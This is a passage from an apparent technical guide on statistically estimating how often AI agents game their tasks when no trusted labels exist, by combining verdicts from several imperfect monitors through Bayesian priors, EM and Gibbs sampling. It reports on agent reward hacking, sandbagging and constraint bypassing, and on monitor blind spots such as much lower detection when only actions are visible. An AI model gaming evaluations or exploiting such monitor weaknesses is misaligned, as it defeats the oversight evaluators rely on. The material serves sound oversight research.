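In the running example, the verdicts of two monitors on one group of runs are consistent with any prevalence between 4.3% and 35.7%, and most models that allow for shared errors leave a similarly wide range. An evaluator can narrow the range with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the verdicts. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the verdicts. Software reports a posterior interval even when the data contain little information, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the answer came from the prior.

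### Priors as imagined earlier runs

The usual prior for a proportion p is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1)(1 − p)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). As a prior for a monitor's sensitivity, it carries about as much information as a + b earlier gamed runs of which the monitor flagged a. If the monitor then flags x of n more runs known to be gamed, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). In a latent class model nobody knows which runs are gamed, but the prior is still weighed against the real runs as if it were a + b additional gamed runs.

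Few people think in beta distributions, so an evaluator usually starts from a range, such as "between 70% and 95%, and I am 95% sure". Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, convert a range by taking its midpoint as the mean m and a quarter of its width as the standard deviation s. Then

a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 and a = m(a + b)

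For 70% to 95%, m is 0.825 and s is 0.0625, which gives Beta(29.7, 6.3). The central 95% of this distribution runs from about 69% to 93%, close enough to the stated range.

The sum a + b is a useful check on overconfidence. Here it is 36, so the prior carries about as much information as 36 runs known to be gamed. Narrower ranges imply much larger sums. Ling and colleagues used a range of 70% to 80% for the sensitivity of a tuberculosis skin test, which converts to Beta(224.25, 74.75), equivalent to testing 299 people known to be infected. They had a meta-analysis to support that range, but a few dozen transcripts would not support a ten-point range for an LLM judge.

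### Two tests, one group and a panel of experts

Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, used such priors to estimate prevalence from two tests in a single group. Earlier methods had dealt with the two surplus unknowns by treating some error rates as exactly known. Joseph and colleagues replaced the fixed values with distributions. Their data were the survey of 162 Cambodian refugees that Dendukuri and Joseph later reanalysed, and a panel of specialists in tropical disease supplied the ranges:

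| Quantity | Experts' range | Prior | Imagined people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of microscopy | 5% to 45% | Beta(4.44, 13.31) | 18 |
| Specificity of microscopy | 90% to 100% | Beta(71.25, 3.75) | 75 |
| Sensitivity of antibody test | 65% to 95% | Beta(21.96, 5.49) | 27 |
| Specificity of antibody test | 35% to 100% | Beta(4.1, 1.76) | 6 |

The prior for prevalence was flat. The antibody test alone gave a 95% interval for prevalence of 23% to 99%, microscopy alone gave 41% to 98%, and the two together gave the 52% to 91% mentioned earlier.

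The data informed some quantities much more than others. The interval for the antibody test's sensitivity moved from 63–92% in the prior to 80–95% in the posterior. The interval for its specificity barely moved, from 31–96% to 36–96%, because the model classified only about 39 people as uninfected. The prior for microscopy's specificity had the weight of 75 imagined uninfected people, about twice as many as the real ones.

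Joseph and colleagues also varied the priors. The interval for the prevalence was 41–91% when they made every prior range ten percentage points wider, and 58–94% when they made every range ten points narrower. Treating the error rates as exact was much worse, because it made the interval far too narrow. If the antibody test had a sensitivity of exactly 80% and a specificity of exactly 70%, that test alone would put the prevalence between 78% and 99%, less than a third as wide as the interval that allowed for uncertainty in those rates.

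### What the prior decides

In the running example, false-alarm rates of 5% for monitor A and 10% for monitor B gave a prevalence of 10%. With rates of 2% and 5% instead, the same flag rates and covariance give

π/(1 − π) = (0.125 − 0.02)(0.15 − 0.05)/0.03375 = 0.311

so π = 23.7%. Both solutions fit the four counts exactly, so more runs of the same kind would not help the evaluator choose between them.

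Gustafson (2002), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability, and Prior Information*, explains what happens when the evaluator uses distributions instead of fixed values. He rewrites the unknowns as two sets, φI and φN, chosen so that the distribution of the data depends only on φI. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(φN | φI, data) = p(φN | φI)

As data accumulate, the posterior for φI shrinks to a point. The posterior for φN converges to the prior for φN conditional on that value of φI, which generally has some width that more data cannot remove.

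For A and B, φI consists of the two flag rates and the covariance, and the two false-alarm rates can serve as φN. The sensitivities then follow:

SeA = μA + cAB/(μB − fB) and SeB = μB + cAB/(μA − fA)

A's sensitivity therefore depends on B's false-alarm rate, so evidence about either one informs the other. Since sensitivity cannot exceed 1, the data also rule out false-alarm rates above 8.5% for A and 11.1% for B. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*, in which the data provide no direct information about φN but limit the values it can take.

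With unlimited runs, the posterior density of a pair of false-alarm rates is its prior density multiplied by (1 − π)/π, a factor that comes from the change of variables. The table shows the resulting posteriors for three analysts. Each treats all values within the stated ranges as equally likely, has flat priors for the prevalence and the sensitivities, and requires a positive J.

| False-alarm rate of A | False-alarm rate of B | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
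|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 7% | 8% to 12% | 10.0% | 6.7% to 14.8% |
| 1% to 3% | 3% to 7% | 23.3% | 19.3% to 27.8% |
| anything | anything | 13.7% | 5.7% to 29.6% |

The analysts in the top two rows have read the same unlimited set of verdicts and made no calculation errors, yet their intervals do not overlap. They disagree about the monitors by a few percentage points, which is well within what one would expect from two reasonable people who had never seen trusted labels.

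A third monitor changes this if its errors are independent of the others'. For example, *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection* combined three tests in two age groups, and altering the priors by 10% did not substantially change the results. That stability shows that the data outweighed the priors, but it is not evidence that the tests' errors were independent.

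### When to prefer a model the data cannot settle

Sensible priors mattered much more than identifiability in a simulation by Gustafson, although the usual advice is to simplify a model until the data identify it or to add a second group of runs. The simulation had two tests on 2,000 people in two groups, with an average prevalence of 30% and a difference of seven percentage points between the groups. The two-group Hui-Walter model was correct for these data, but with flat priors its estimates of the average prevalence had a root-mean-square error of 6.4 points because the groups were so similar. A one-group model, which ignored the division and was therefore not identifiable, had an error of 1.9 points when each of the four accuracy rates had a Beta(18, 4) prior and 3.7 points with a Beta(10, 1) prior. Giving the two-group model the Beta(18, 4) prior reduced its error to 2.1 points.

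The prior can also fail badly. In a second set of simulations, one test had a specificity of only 0.65, which is very unlikely under the Beta(18, 4) prior. The one-group model still had a smaller typical error than the two-group model with flat priors (7.6 points versus 13.3), but its 80% intervals contained the true prevalence in only 4% of the simulated data sets.

These simulations compared the one-group model with a correct but weakly identified one. Gustafson also simulated tests with shared errors, which made the two-group model wrong, and compared it with a larger, non-identifiable model that included covariance terms. When the tests' errors had a correlation of 0.125 within each class, the wrong model had a typical error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the larger model. However, its 80% intervals contained the truth only 4% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger model.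 At a correlation of 0.25, these figures fell to 0% for the wrong model and 23% for the larger one. The larger model therefore represented uncertainty better but did not give better point estimates, and even its intervals failed when the correlation was well above the values its prior made likely.

In one case from the running example, the model without a unique solution does better on both counts. When A's sensitivity fell from 0.80 in group 1 to 0.50 in group 2, the Hui-Walter design estimated a prevalence of 19.2% for group 1, where the true value was 10%. The analyst in the top row of the table, who uses group 1 alone, gets 6.7% to 14.8%. The analyst in the second row does no better than the Hui-Walter design. The choice therefore depends on whether the assumption that makes the model identifiable is more doubtful than the ranges for the error rates. If the evaluator has evidence for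 the ranges and the groups differ in ways that probably affect the monitors, the better choice is to use one group and a prior that reflects the evaluator's actual uncertainty.

### Why flat priors are not neutral

Analysts who want to avoid influencing the result often give every unknown a uniform prior between 0 and 1. For sensitivity and specificity, this implies a strange prior on J. Because J is their sum minus 1, its prior is triangular with a peak at 0, and half of the probability falls on monitors that flag clean runs more often than gamed ones.

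Requiring J to be positive removes that half. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic test evaluation* that it also gives sensitivity and specificity each an effective prior resembling Beta(2, 1), which favours high values, and that analysts should consider the two priors together. The mean false-alarm rate under this prior is still one third.

Zhang and Martinez impose the restriction differently. They write v for the total error rate, f + (1 − Se), and u for the share of it that comes from false alarms, so that f = uv and 1 − Se = (1 − u)v. Any v below 1 gives a positive J, and both u and v get uniform priors. A cruder method is to require the sensitivity and the specificity each to exceed one half. All of these priors look flat on some scale, but they imply different things:

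| Prior | Mean of J | Chance that f is below 5% | Chance that Se is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se and Sp uniform | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Se and Sp uniform, J above 0 | 0.33 | 10% | 25% |
| u and v uniform | 0.50 | 20% | 15% |
| Se and Sp uniform above 0.5 | 0.50 | 10% | 0% |

The prior in the last row rules out careful monitors that catch fewer than half of the gamed runs. For the two-monitor data, requiring both sensitivities to be at least one half lowers the highest possible prevalence from 35.7% to 20.5%. An evaluator who meant only to rule out the mirror solution would unintentionally discard nearly half the range. The restriction should therefore apply to the sum of each monitor's two error rates.

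Uniform priors on the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity also imply a 65% chance that a monitor's flag rate lies between 25% and 75%, and only a 5.5% chance that it is 12.5% or less. Requiring a positive J doesn't change either figure. Most evaluators would be surprised if a monitor flagged half of an ordinary set of runs, so these priors do not describe their beliefs.

A flat prior on prevalence matters most when gaming is rare. Suppose agents game 1% of runs and only monitor A reads the runs, flagging 5.75% of them. The evaluator knows that A's sensitivity is 0.80 and thinks its false-alarm rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 3% to 7%. False-alarm rates above 5.75% are impossible because they would make the prevalence negative, and the remaining rates imply prevalences from 0% to 3.6%. With unlimited runs and a flat prior on prevalence, the posterior median is 1.8%, nearly double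 the true prevalence. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, whose mean is 1%, the median is 0.7%.

The flat prior produces a high estimate here because it treats 3% and 0.3% as equally plausible. Whether that is reasonable depends on the tasks. Judges flagged more than half of the runs in BAITBENCH, which is designed to tempt agents, while the search of successful CyBench runs found gaming in 3.4%. For ordinary tasks, an evaluator should try at least one prior that puts most of its weight on low values.

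### Where evidence about monitors comes from

Ling and colleagues note that a model of two tests in one group needs informative priors on at least two quantities, and on at least four if the tests' errors may be related. For monitors of gaming, these priors can come from a few collections of labelled runs, since there is no panel of specialists with decades of experience to consult. Each collection has a bias that an evaluator should allow for.

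MALT, a labelled collection of real agent runs that METR built to validate its monitors, contains 103 unprompted runs in which an agent tried to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task, and 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as benign. The best monitor caught 87% of the gamed runs at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. That is roughly 90 out of 103, so an evaluator might use Beta(90, 13) as the prior for a similar monitor's sensitivity, with a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%.

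This would be too confident. METR found the gamed runs in MALT through anomalous scores, keyword searches and automated classification, then reviewed them by hand. Gaming that leaves no unusual score or telltale word is probably under-represented, and monitors are also likely to miss it. METR says its monitors failed to flag a few obvious cases that it found by other methods. It also warns that the frequency of gaming in MALT is not a meaningful base rate, so MALT should not inform the prior for prevalence.

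The prior for the false-alarm rate needs the same care, because METR chose the cutoff to give a rate of 5%, and another cutoff would give another rate. The prior should come from the reviewed runs, which are the only ones METR reports results on. MALT also has a larger set of 8,229 runs that METR presumes benign, with an estimated label error of 6%. If all of those errors were gamed runs, a monitor that caught 87% of gaming and had a true false-alarm rate of 5% would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 9.9% on this set.

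A prior must also match the evidence given to the monitor. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a monitor to score runs with exploits. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor caught 82% of them when given the agent's full reasoning, but only 44% when given just tool calls and their output. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting gaming, though it had few suitable runs for that comparison. Because these results differ so much, the prior for a monitor given only actions should be wide.

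Natural examples of gaming are scarce, so researchers often create them by planting gaming in honest runs or prompting agents to game. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely gamed research tasks when the instructions prohibited it. Its benchmark, HackBench, therefore combines 41 runs with natural gaming and 128 originally honest runs into which a language model inserted gaming commands. On average, the best of eight monitors found 73% of the gaming commands in a run. A monitor can correctly flag a run without finding every command, so this figure isn't the monitor's sensitivity. Because every run in HackBench contains gaming, the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a monitor flags an honest run.

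Prompted misbehaviour may be easier to catch than natural misbehaviour. METR had little success prompting models to game their tasks. Its 1,505 prompted runs instead show sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which METR describes as often obvious. Li and colleagues cite two other studies which suggest that existing monitoring benchmarks overestimate monitors' performance because their runs are short and their hacks lack variety. Planted gaming could also be harder to find than natural gaming if whoever inserts it hides it carefully, so the bias could go in either direction.

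One response is to keep the measured detection rate but give the evidence less weight. Dividing both numbers in Beta(90, 13) by five gives Beta(18, 2.6), with a 95% interval of about 70% to 98%. This leaves the mean at 87%, so an evaluator who expects natural gaming to be harder to detect should lower the mean too. For example, a range of 50% to 95% corresponds to Beta(10.7, 4.1), which carries the weight of about 15 runs.

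*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples of good and bad behaviour, 876 of them in a specification-gaming category. Across all categories, the share of misbehaviour a model missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as much. Knowing only that a monitor is a language model therefore justifies little more than a very wide prior on its error rates.

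In the same results, models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates. Separate beta priors for sensitivity and specificity leave out this correlation, so they give too much weight to monitors for which both are very high or very low.

Error rates for one kind of misbehaviour are also a poor guide to error rates for another. After Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect insecure code, its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Even the miss rates for specification gaming are probably too low for real runs, which include cases on which experts would disagree, because Yang and colleagues kept an example only if two experts agreed that it was gaming.

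A monitor's measured accuracy can depend as much on how gaming is defined as on difficulty. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 173,561 coding runs separately for attempted and successful shortcuts. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a gamed run higher than a clean one (0.5 is guessing). On problems with editable tests, monitors trained to recognise successful shortcuts had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99 for successes but only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts. A published accuracy figure is therefore of little use as a prior if it is based on a different definition of gaming from the evaluator's.

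*Runs where gaming was supposedly impossible* are a natural source for the prior on the false-alarm rate, but closing the known loopholes may not close all of them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. If A scored runs like these and the evaluator treated them all as clean, its 5% false-alarm rate would appear to be 5.6%. That error is small compared with the width of most priors. A larger concern is that honest work in a locked-down environment may look different from honest work elsewhere and trigger fewer false alarms.

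The evaluator should not take a prior from the runs used to tune the monitor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge matched human labels 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

### Limits in place of priors

An evaluator may be willing to say that a false-alarm rate is between 3% and 7% without saying which values in that range are more likely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such limits directly. It finds the failure rate and the judge's two error rates that make the data most probable, while keeping the error rates within set intervals. The method needs human labels on some of the items to set these intervals. By default, each interval is the central 75%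 of the beta posterior for that error rate.

Tight limits on the error rates reduce the variance of the estimate but bias it if they are wrong. Shen and colleagues analyze this trade-off in the extreme case where each error rate is fixed at one value. The bias from a wrong value remains as the data grow, while the reduction in variance shrinks, so a wrong value can improve the estimate in a small study and worsen it in a large one. A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10%, that is nine times as much. An evaluator with limited time should therefore spend it on the evidence for the false-alarm rate.

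In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods without them. The reduction was up to about 30% when Shen and colleagues set separate limits for different levels of judge confidence. These gains are modest because the human labels already identified the failure rate. The theory doesn't cover the default procedure, which uses the same labels to set the limits and to fit the model.

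Without any labels, if A's false-alarm rate is between 3% and 7% and B's is between 8% and 12%, every prevalence from 5.9% to 16.5% fits the two-monitor data equally well. The uniform prior over the same limits gave a 95% interval of 6.7% to 14.8%, which is narrower only because the prior treats combinations with both rates near their extremes as unlikely. If the evaluator has no reason to believe those combinations are unlikely, the wider range is the right one to report.

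### A routine for choosing and testing priors

Before looking at the verdicts, the evaluator should simulate data from the prior. Each simulation draws a prevalence and a set of error rates from their priors, then generates a table of flags for the planned number of runs. If many of the tables have flag rates or overlaps that the evaluator considers absurd, the priors need to be revised. Flat priors tend to produce such tables. Simulation is also the easiest way to show a prior to colleagues, who may not be able to judge Beta(10.7, 4.1) but will know whether a monitor could plausibly flag half of all runs.

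The next step is to write down at least three priors that a reasonable person could defend, and to fit the model under each. One could stay close to the published error rates, another could assume that natural gaming is much harder to detect, and a third could assume more false alarms on ambiguous honest work. Joseph and colleagues recommended reporting results for a range of priors whenever there is considerable controversy about them, and there nearly always is for monitors of gaming. All the estimates belong in the main results, beside the priors that produced them. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, and picking one after seeing the results would be worse.

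Finally, the evaluator should check whether the priors conflict with the data. With two monitors, priors on two quantities only supply what the counts leave undetermined, but a prior on a third quantity can be tested. The analyst who put B's false-alarm rate between 3% and 7% also implied, by the formula for SeA, that A's sensitivity is between 41% and 55%. If labelled runs suggest that A catches 70% to 95% of gaming, the two beliefs cannot both be right under this model. A false-alarm rate above 12% for B would conflict with the counts alone, because A would then have to catch more than 100% of gaming.

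Such a conflict may mean that a prior is wrong, but shared errors could also produce it, so the evaluator should recheck the independence assumption before adjusting any range. Widening a prior until the conflict disappears would only hide the problem. A lack of conflict is only weak evidence that the priors are right. The priors that led to estimates of 10.0% and 23.3% were both consistent with the four counts, and only other information, such as a third kind of monitor or trusted labels, could show which estimate was closer to the true rate.

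## Fitting the model and checking the fit

The three-monitor and two-group examples had exact solutions because their counts were expected values. Real counts contain sampling error, which can make the formulas give impossible answers, such as a sensitivity above 1, and larger designs have no simple formula. Analysts therefore fit the model with an algorithm that improves its estimates in rounds. The two standard algorithms both rely on the fact that we could find the error rates by counting if we knew which runs were gamed, and could work out how likely each run is to be gamed if we knew the prevalence and the error rates.

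### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) looks for the values that maximise the likelihood. It starts from a guess at the prevalence and the error rates. The expectation step gives each pattern of flags y a probability of gaming:

p(y) = π·P(y | gamed) / [π·P(y | gamed) + (1 − π)·P(y | clean)]

The maximisation step then splits the runs with each pattern between the two classes in that proportion. If n(y) of the N runs show pattern y, the expected number of gamed runs is G = Σ n(y)·p(y), and the new estimates are

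π = G/N

Seⱼ = (expected gamed runs that monitor j flags)/G

fⱼ = (expected clean runs that monitor j flags)/(N − G)

These values go back into the first formula, and the two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

In the running example of 10,000 runs and monitors A, B and C, A alone flags 556.9 runs. With the true values, the product for this pattern is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.016 if the run is gamed and 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.0397 if it is not, so p(y) is 29% and the expected number of gamed runs is 160. Among the 7,581 runs that no monitor flags, the expected number is 40. Over all eight patterns the expected total is 1,000, and A flags 800 of those. The maximisation step therefore returns the same prevalence of 10% and sensitivity of 0.80 for A, and further EM steps leave the estimates unchanged.

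EM takes longer to converge from a poorer starting guess. If it starts with a prevalence of 20%, and with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.90 for every monitor, the first round already gives a prevalence of 10.0%. That is a coincidence, because A's sensitivity is still 0.69 and only reaches 0.73 in the next round. The stopping rule should therefore use the likelihood rather than a single estimate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted such a model to two language-model classifiers of code comments and stopped when the log-likelihood changed by less than 0.000001 or after 100 rounds.

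With several groups, the expectation step uses each group's own prevalence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives the updates, which estimate each group's prevalence from that group's runs and the error rates from all runs together.

### The Gibbs sampler

EM returns one best-fitting set of values. A Gibbs sampler draws thousands of sets from the posterior distribution, so it also shows the uncertainty and takes account of the priors. Joseph and colleagues introduced the version for diagnostic tests. Each cycle has three steps:

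1. For each pattern, compute p(y) from the current values and draw the number of gamed runs from a binomial distribution. For the 557 runs that only A flags, this number is usually between about 139 and 181.
2. Add up the gamed runs and draw the prevalence from Beta(a + G, b + N − G), where Beta(a, b) is its prior.
3. Draw each sensitivity from a beta distribution that adds the monitor's hits and misses among the gamed runs to its prior, and each specificity in the same way from the clean runs.

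Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles, discarded the first 500 and repeated the analysis from several starting points. The saved draws give an interval for any quantity, including the number of true cases with each pattern of results. In their refugee survey, about 10 of the 35 people with two negative tests were probably infected.

Kadane (2026), in *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests*, replaces the separate error rates of related tests with one table of their joint results, which allows any dependence among those tests. Kadane was interested in the tests rather than the prevalence, so his sampler sets the prevalence to the average of the p(y) instead of drawing it. An evaluator who wants to report the prevalence of gaming should draw it, because using the average leaves out part of the uncertainty in the prevalence.

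Few evaluators need to program any of this themselves. General packages such as JAGS and Stan do the sampling, and Denwood and colleagues recommend a function in the R package runjags that writes the model, including the necessary constraints and some checks of fit.

### Using the probabilities of single runs

The p(y) values help a reviewer decide which runs to read. The reviewer will find one gamed run in every three or four that only A flagged, compared with about one in every 190 that have no flags.

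The fitted probabilities are less suited to judging individual runs. A probability of 29% does not justify disqualifying a submission, and a high probability is only as reliable as the model, as the hearing tests showed. The probabilities also depend on the quality of the monitors. Zhang and Martinez used AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, to measure how well the fitted probabilities ranked single answers. The average AUC was 0.96 for judges with J above 0.8 and 0.48 for those with J below 0.2.

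Counting the runs with a probability above 50% is also a mistake. In the running example these are the runs with at least two flags, so the count is 770, the same as the majority vote. Summing all the probabilities gives the correct 1,000, because it includes the 160 gamed runs that only A flagged and the 40 that nobody flagged.

The sum is accurate only for runs with the prevalence that the model assumed. In a group where agents game 40% of runs, a flag from A alone means a 71% chance of gaming, compared with 29% in the 10% group. An evaluator who applied the 10% group's probabilities to this group would get an average of 30% instead of 40%. Comparing agents or task families therefore requires fitting a separate prevalence for each.

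### When the computation goes wrong

If two of four Gibbs chains settle on the mirror solution, in which "gamed" and "clean" swap names, the prevalence averaged over the four chains is 50% and A's average sensitivity is 0.43, although no chain was ever near those values. Each chain can still look steady. Xiao, Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal (2025) explain in *Bayesian Identification and Estimation of Growth Mixture Models* that Gibbs samplers rarely switch between the two solutions midway, because nearly all the runs would have to change class at once.

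Comparing chains with different starting points reveals the problem. The usual measure, R̂, is roughly the variance of all draws pooled divided by the variance within chains. It should be close to 1, and many analysts treat 1.10 as the upper limit. Kadane checked a single long chain with Geweke's test, which compares the mean of the first 10% of draws with that of the last 50%. This test can detect that a chain is still drifting, but not that there is a second solution the chain never reached.

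The remedy is to require a positive J. This works best for a monitor that clearly separates the classes, since a monitor with J near zero can have a slightly positive J in both solutions. Hanada and Futami instead let EM finish, then swap the class names if necessary. They swap them for all monitors and groups at once, because swapping only one monitor's error rates would give values that no longer fit the data.

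Other peaks are harder to handle because they are real alternatives rather than relabelled copies. The 2024 simulation study *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* fitted the independence model to data in which two of four tests tended to miss the same cases. In one setting only 62% of the fits converged, and the estimates were nearly right for some data sets and far off for others. The usual precaution is to run EM from twenty or more random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. But as Hanada and Futami point out, no number of starts proves that the best solution is among those found. If two peaks have almost the same likelihood, both belong in the results.

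It is best to avoid starting EM with the same probability of gaming for every pattern, because it then computes equal flag rates for both classes and its estimates stop changing. Kadane's sampler started at 0.5 for every pattern, but its random draws soon made the two classes' flag rates differ.

If the data do not identify the model, different starting values lead to different estimates with the same likelihood, and trying more of them cannot help. The study of GitHub comments used two classifiers and one group, which provide too little information to identify a model with any number of categories. It took its starting values from 400 human labels and added small imaginary counts that favoured accurate classifiers. Those choices, more than the classifiers' outputs, determined which of the equally likely solutions EM found.

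An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 should be checked. EM cannot leave such a value, because once A's sensitivity is 1, every run that A did not flag has zero probability of being gamed, and the next round returns 1 again. Ordinary standard errors are also invalid at 0 or 1. Starting values away from these limits, or a prior worth one or two imaginary runs on each side, will keep the estimate off the boundary. The independence assumption should still be checked, since the independence model also put A's sensitivity at 1.00 when A and B missed some of the same gamed runs.

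A related failure is more likely when gaming is rare. Xiao and colleagues fitted a three-class model to children's reading scores, and in some chains the share of one class fell to almost zero. The class then had so few children that the sampler drew its other parameters from their priors. Those values fit none of the children, so the class stayed empty. When this happens, a plot of the prevalence against the cycle number shows a line that stays near zero, and in the worst case the draws do not change at all.

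Xiao and colleagues solved the problem with more informative priors, but their prior on class sizes would work poorly for gaming. It favoured equal classes and raised the shares of the two smaller ones from about 21% each to 27% and 29%. With 10 gamed runs in 1,000, a comparable Beta(10, 10) prior would double the estimated prevalence even if every label were known. The extra information should go into the priors for the error rates instead.

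Finally, a posterior may match its prior, as it did for the antibody test's specificity in the refugee survey. This will happen to the sensitivities when gaming is rare. Plotting the prior and posterior together reveals the problem, but running longer chains doesn't fix it. The evaluator should then report the interval as an assumption or find a set of runs in which gaming is more common.

Longer chains help when sampling is merely slow. *On implementation of the Gibbs sampler for estimating the accuracy* (2010) relates the number of cycles to the precision of the interval's endpoints. When a fit missed their convergence criteria, Zhang and Martinez reran it with three times as many iterations. Of 182 fits, 14 passed only on the second attempt and one never passed.

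### What a good fit can show

Two statistics compare the observed count O of each pattern with the fitted count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E and G² = 2 Σ O·log(O/E)

If the model is right and the counts are large, both fit statistics follow a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of free probabilities minus the number of unknowns. For three monitors in one group, that is 7 − 7 = 0, so there is no distribution to compare the statistics with, and both are normally zero whether the estimates are right or wrong.

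Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, try to estimate dependence from three tests. Their algorithm holds the dependence terms fixed while EM updates everything else, then recalculates those terms and repeats. There is enough data to estimate the unknowns in each step, but not all of them together, so we can't use the likelihood to show that the final terms are better than the initial ones. In their simulations, a Bayesian model was more precise than their algorithm when the assumed dependences were wrong.

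These designs leave something to test:

| Design | Free probabilities | Unknowns | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 monitors, 1 group | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 monitors, 3 groups | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 monitors, 2 groups | 14 | 8 | 6 |

As the three-group examples showed, a bad fit across groups doesn't reveal which assumption failed, and some violations produce no misfit at all.

When gaming is rare, several patterns may have expected counts below 1, and the chi-squared distribution is then a poor approximation for the χ² statistic. It is better to simulate a few hundred data sets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and see how often the resulting χ² exceeds the observed value.

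### Looking for the monitors that share errors

When a model fits poorly, analysts often look for the pair of tests that causes the misfit. One method subtracts each pair's fitted correlation from its observed correlation and plots the differences. Others compute χ² or G² for each pair's two-by-two table. A large value supposedly marks the pair that needs a dependence term.

The 2024 study tested this practice on 504,000 simulated data sets, 1,000 for each of 504 settings. The settings varied the sample size (500, 2,000 or 5,000 people), the prevalence (20% or 50%) and the accuracy of the tests. Each data set had results from four tests, and only the first two shared errors, always among infected people. The table gives the share of converged fits in which each method raised an alarm.

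| Method | Any misfit | Tests 1 and 2 (truly dependent) | Tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlations | 74.3% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| G² | 64.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² | 67.5% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

The methods flagged tests 3 and 4 about five times as often as tests 1 and 2, the pair that shared misses. In a typical setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the shared misses raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The independence model came close to this, with a fitted agreement of 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests and underestimating the prevalence. These distorted estimates lowered the fitted agreement between tests 3 and 4 to 79%, when the true figure was 82%, so the larger misfit appeared in the pair without shared misses.

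Residual correlations were more misleading with more data. With 5,000 people, they pointed to the wrong pair of tests in 80% of fits and the right pair in 17%. The method worked in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the dependent pair, but in those settings the independence model's estimates were already nearly unbiased.

Overall misfit is a more useful signal but far from reliable. With 500 people, G² failed to detect the dependence in 58% of fits. The lowest prevalence in the study was 20%, and all three methods did worse at 20% than at 50%, so they would probably miss dependence even more often at the lower rates common for gaming. A good fit to a few hundred runs is therefore weak evidence of independence. If the fit is bad, the evaluator should choose the dependence terms based on what is known about how the monitors work. Denwood and colleagues advise against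 adding such terms to any two-test model.

### Rare gaming and repeated tasks

The information in the verdicts comes from the monitors' agreement beyond chance, and there is very little of it when gaming is rare. Suppose agents game 1% of 1,000 runs. Monitors A and B would jointly flag an average of 6.0 runs if their verdicts were unrelated, but they actually jointly flag an average of 9.8. The difference corresponds to a covariance of 0.0037. The covariance of two unrelated monitors with these flag rates has a standard error of about 0.0023, so in many samples the evaluator couldn't tell the real agreement from coincidence.

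With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.0007, and the same covariance is five times the standard error. The evaluator can then be confident that the monitors are reacting to something in common. But the prevalence estimate remains rough, even with monitor C.

These calculations assume that runs are independent, but they aren't if agents attempt each task many times. Agents may game a task with an easy loophole in most of their runs, and never game a sound task. For this reason, Zhang and Martinez took only one response per question. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance of an average by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task.

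If the 10,000 runs in the main example were 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks, with ρ = 0.2, the design effect would be 4.8. The standard error of the prevalence estimate would rise from 0.7 to about 0.9 percentage points if only the gaming clustered by task, and to about 1.5 if the monitors' errors clustered as strongly. Adding tasks would then improve precision much more than adding attempts per task.

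An evaluator can allow for clustering without knowing ρ by drawing 500 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each, and refitting the model. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates over several hundred repetitions. This corrects the interval but doesn't remove bias from the estimate. If several monitors tend to flag honest solutions to the same tasks, their false alarms are correlated, and this biases the estimate in every repetition.

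### Simulating data from known values

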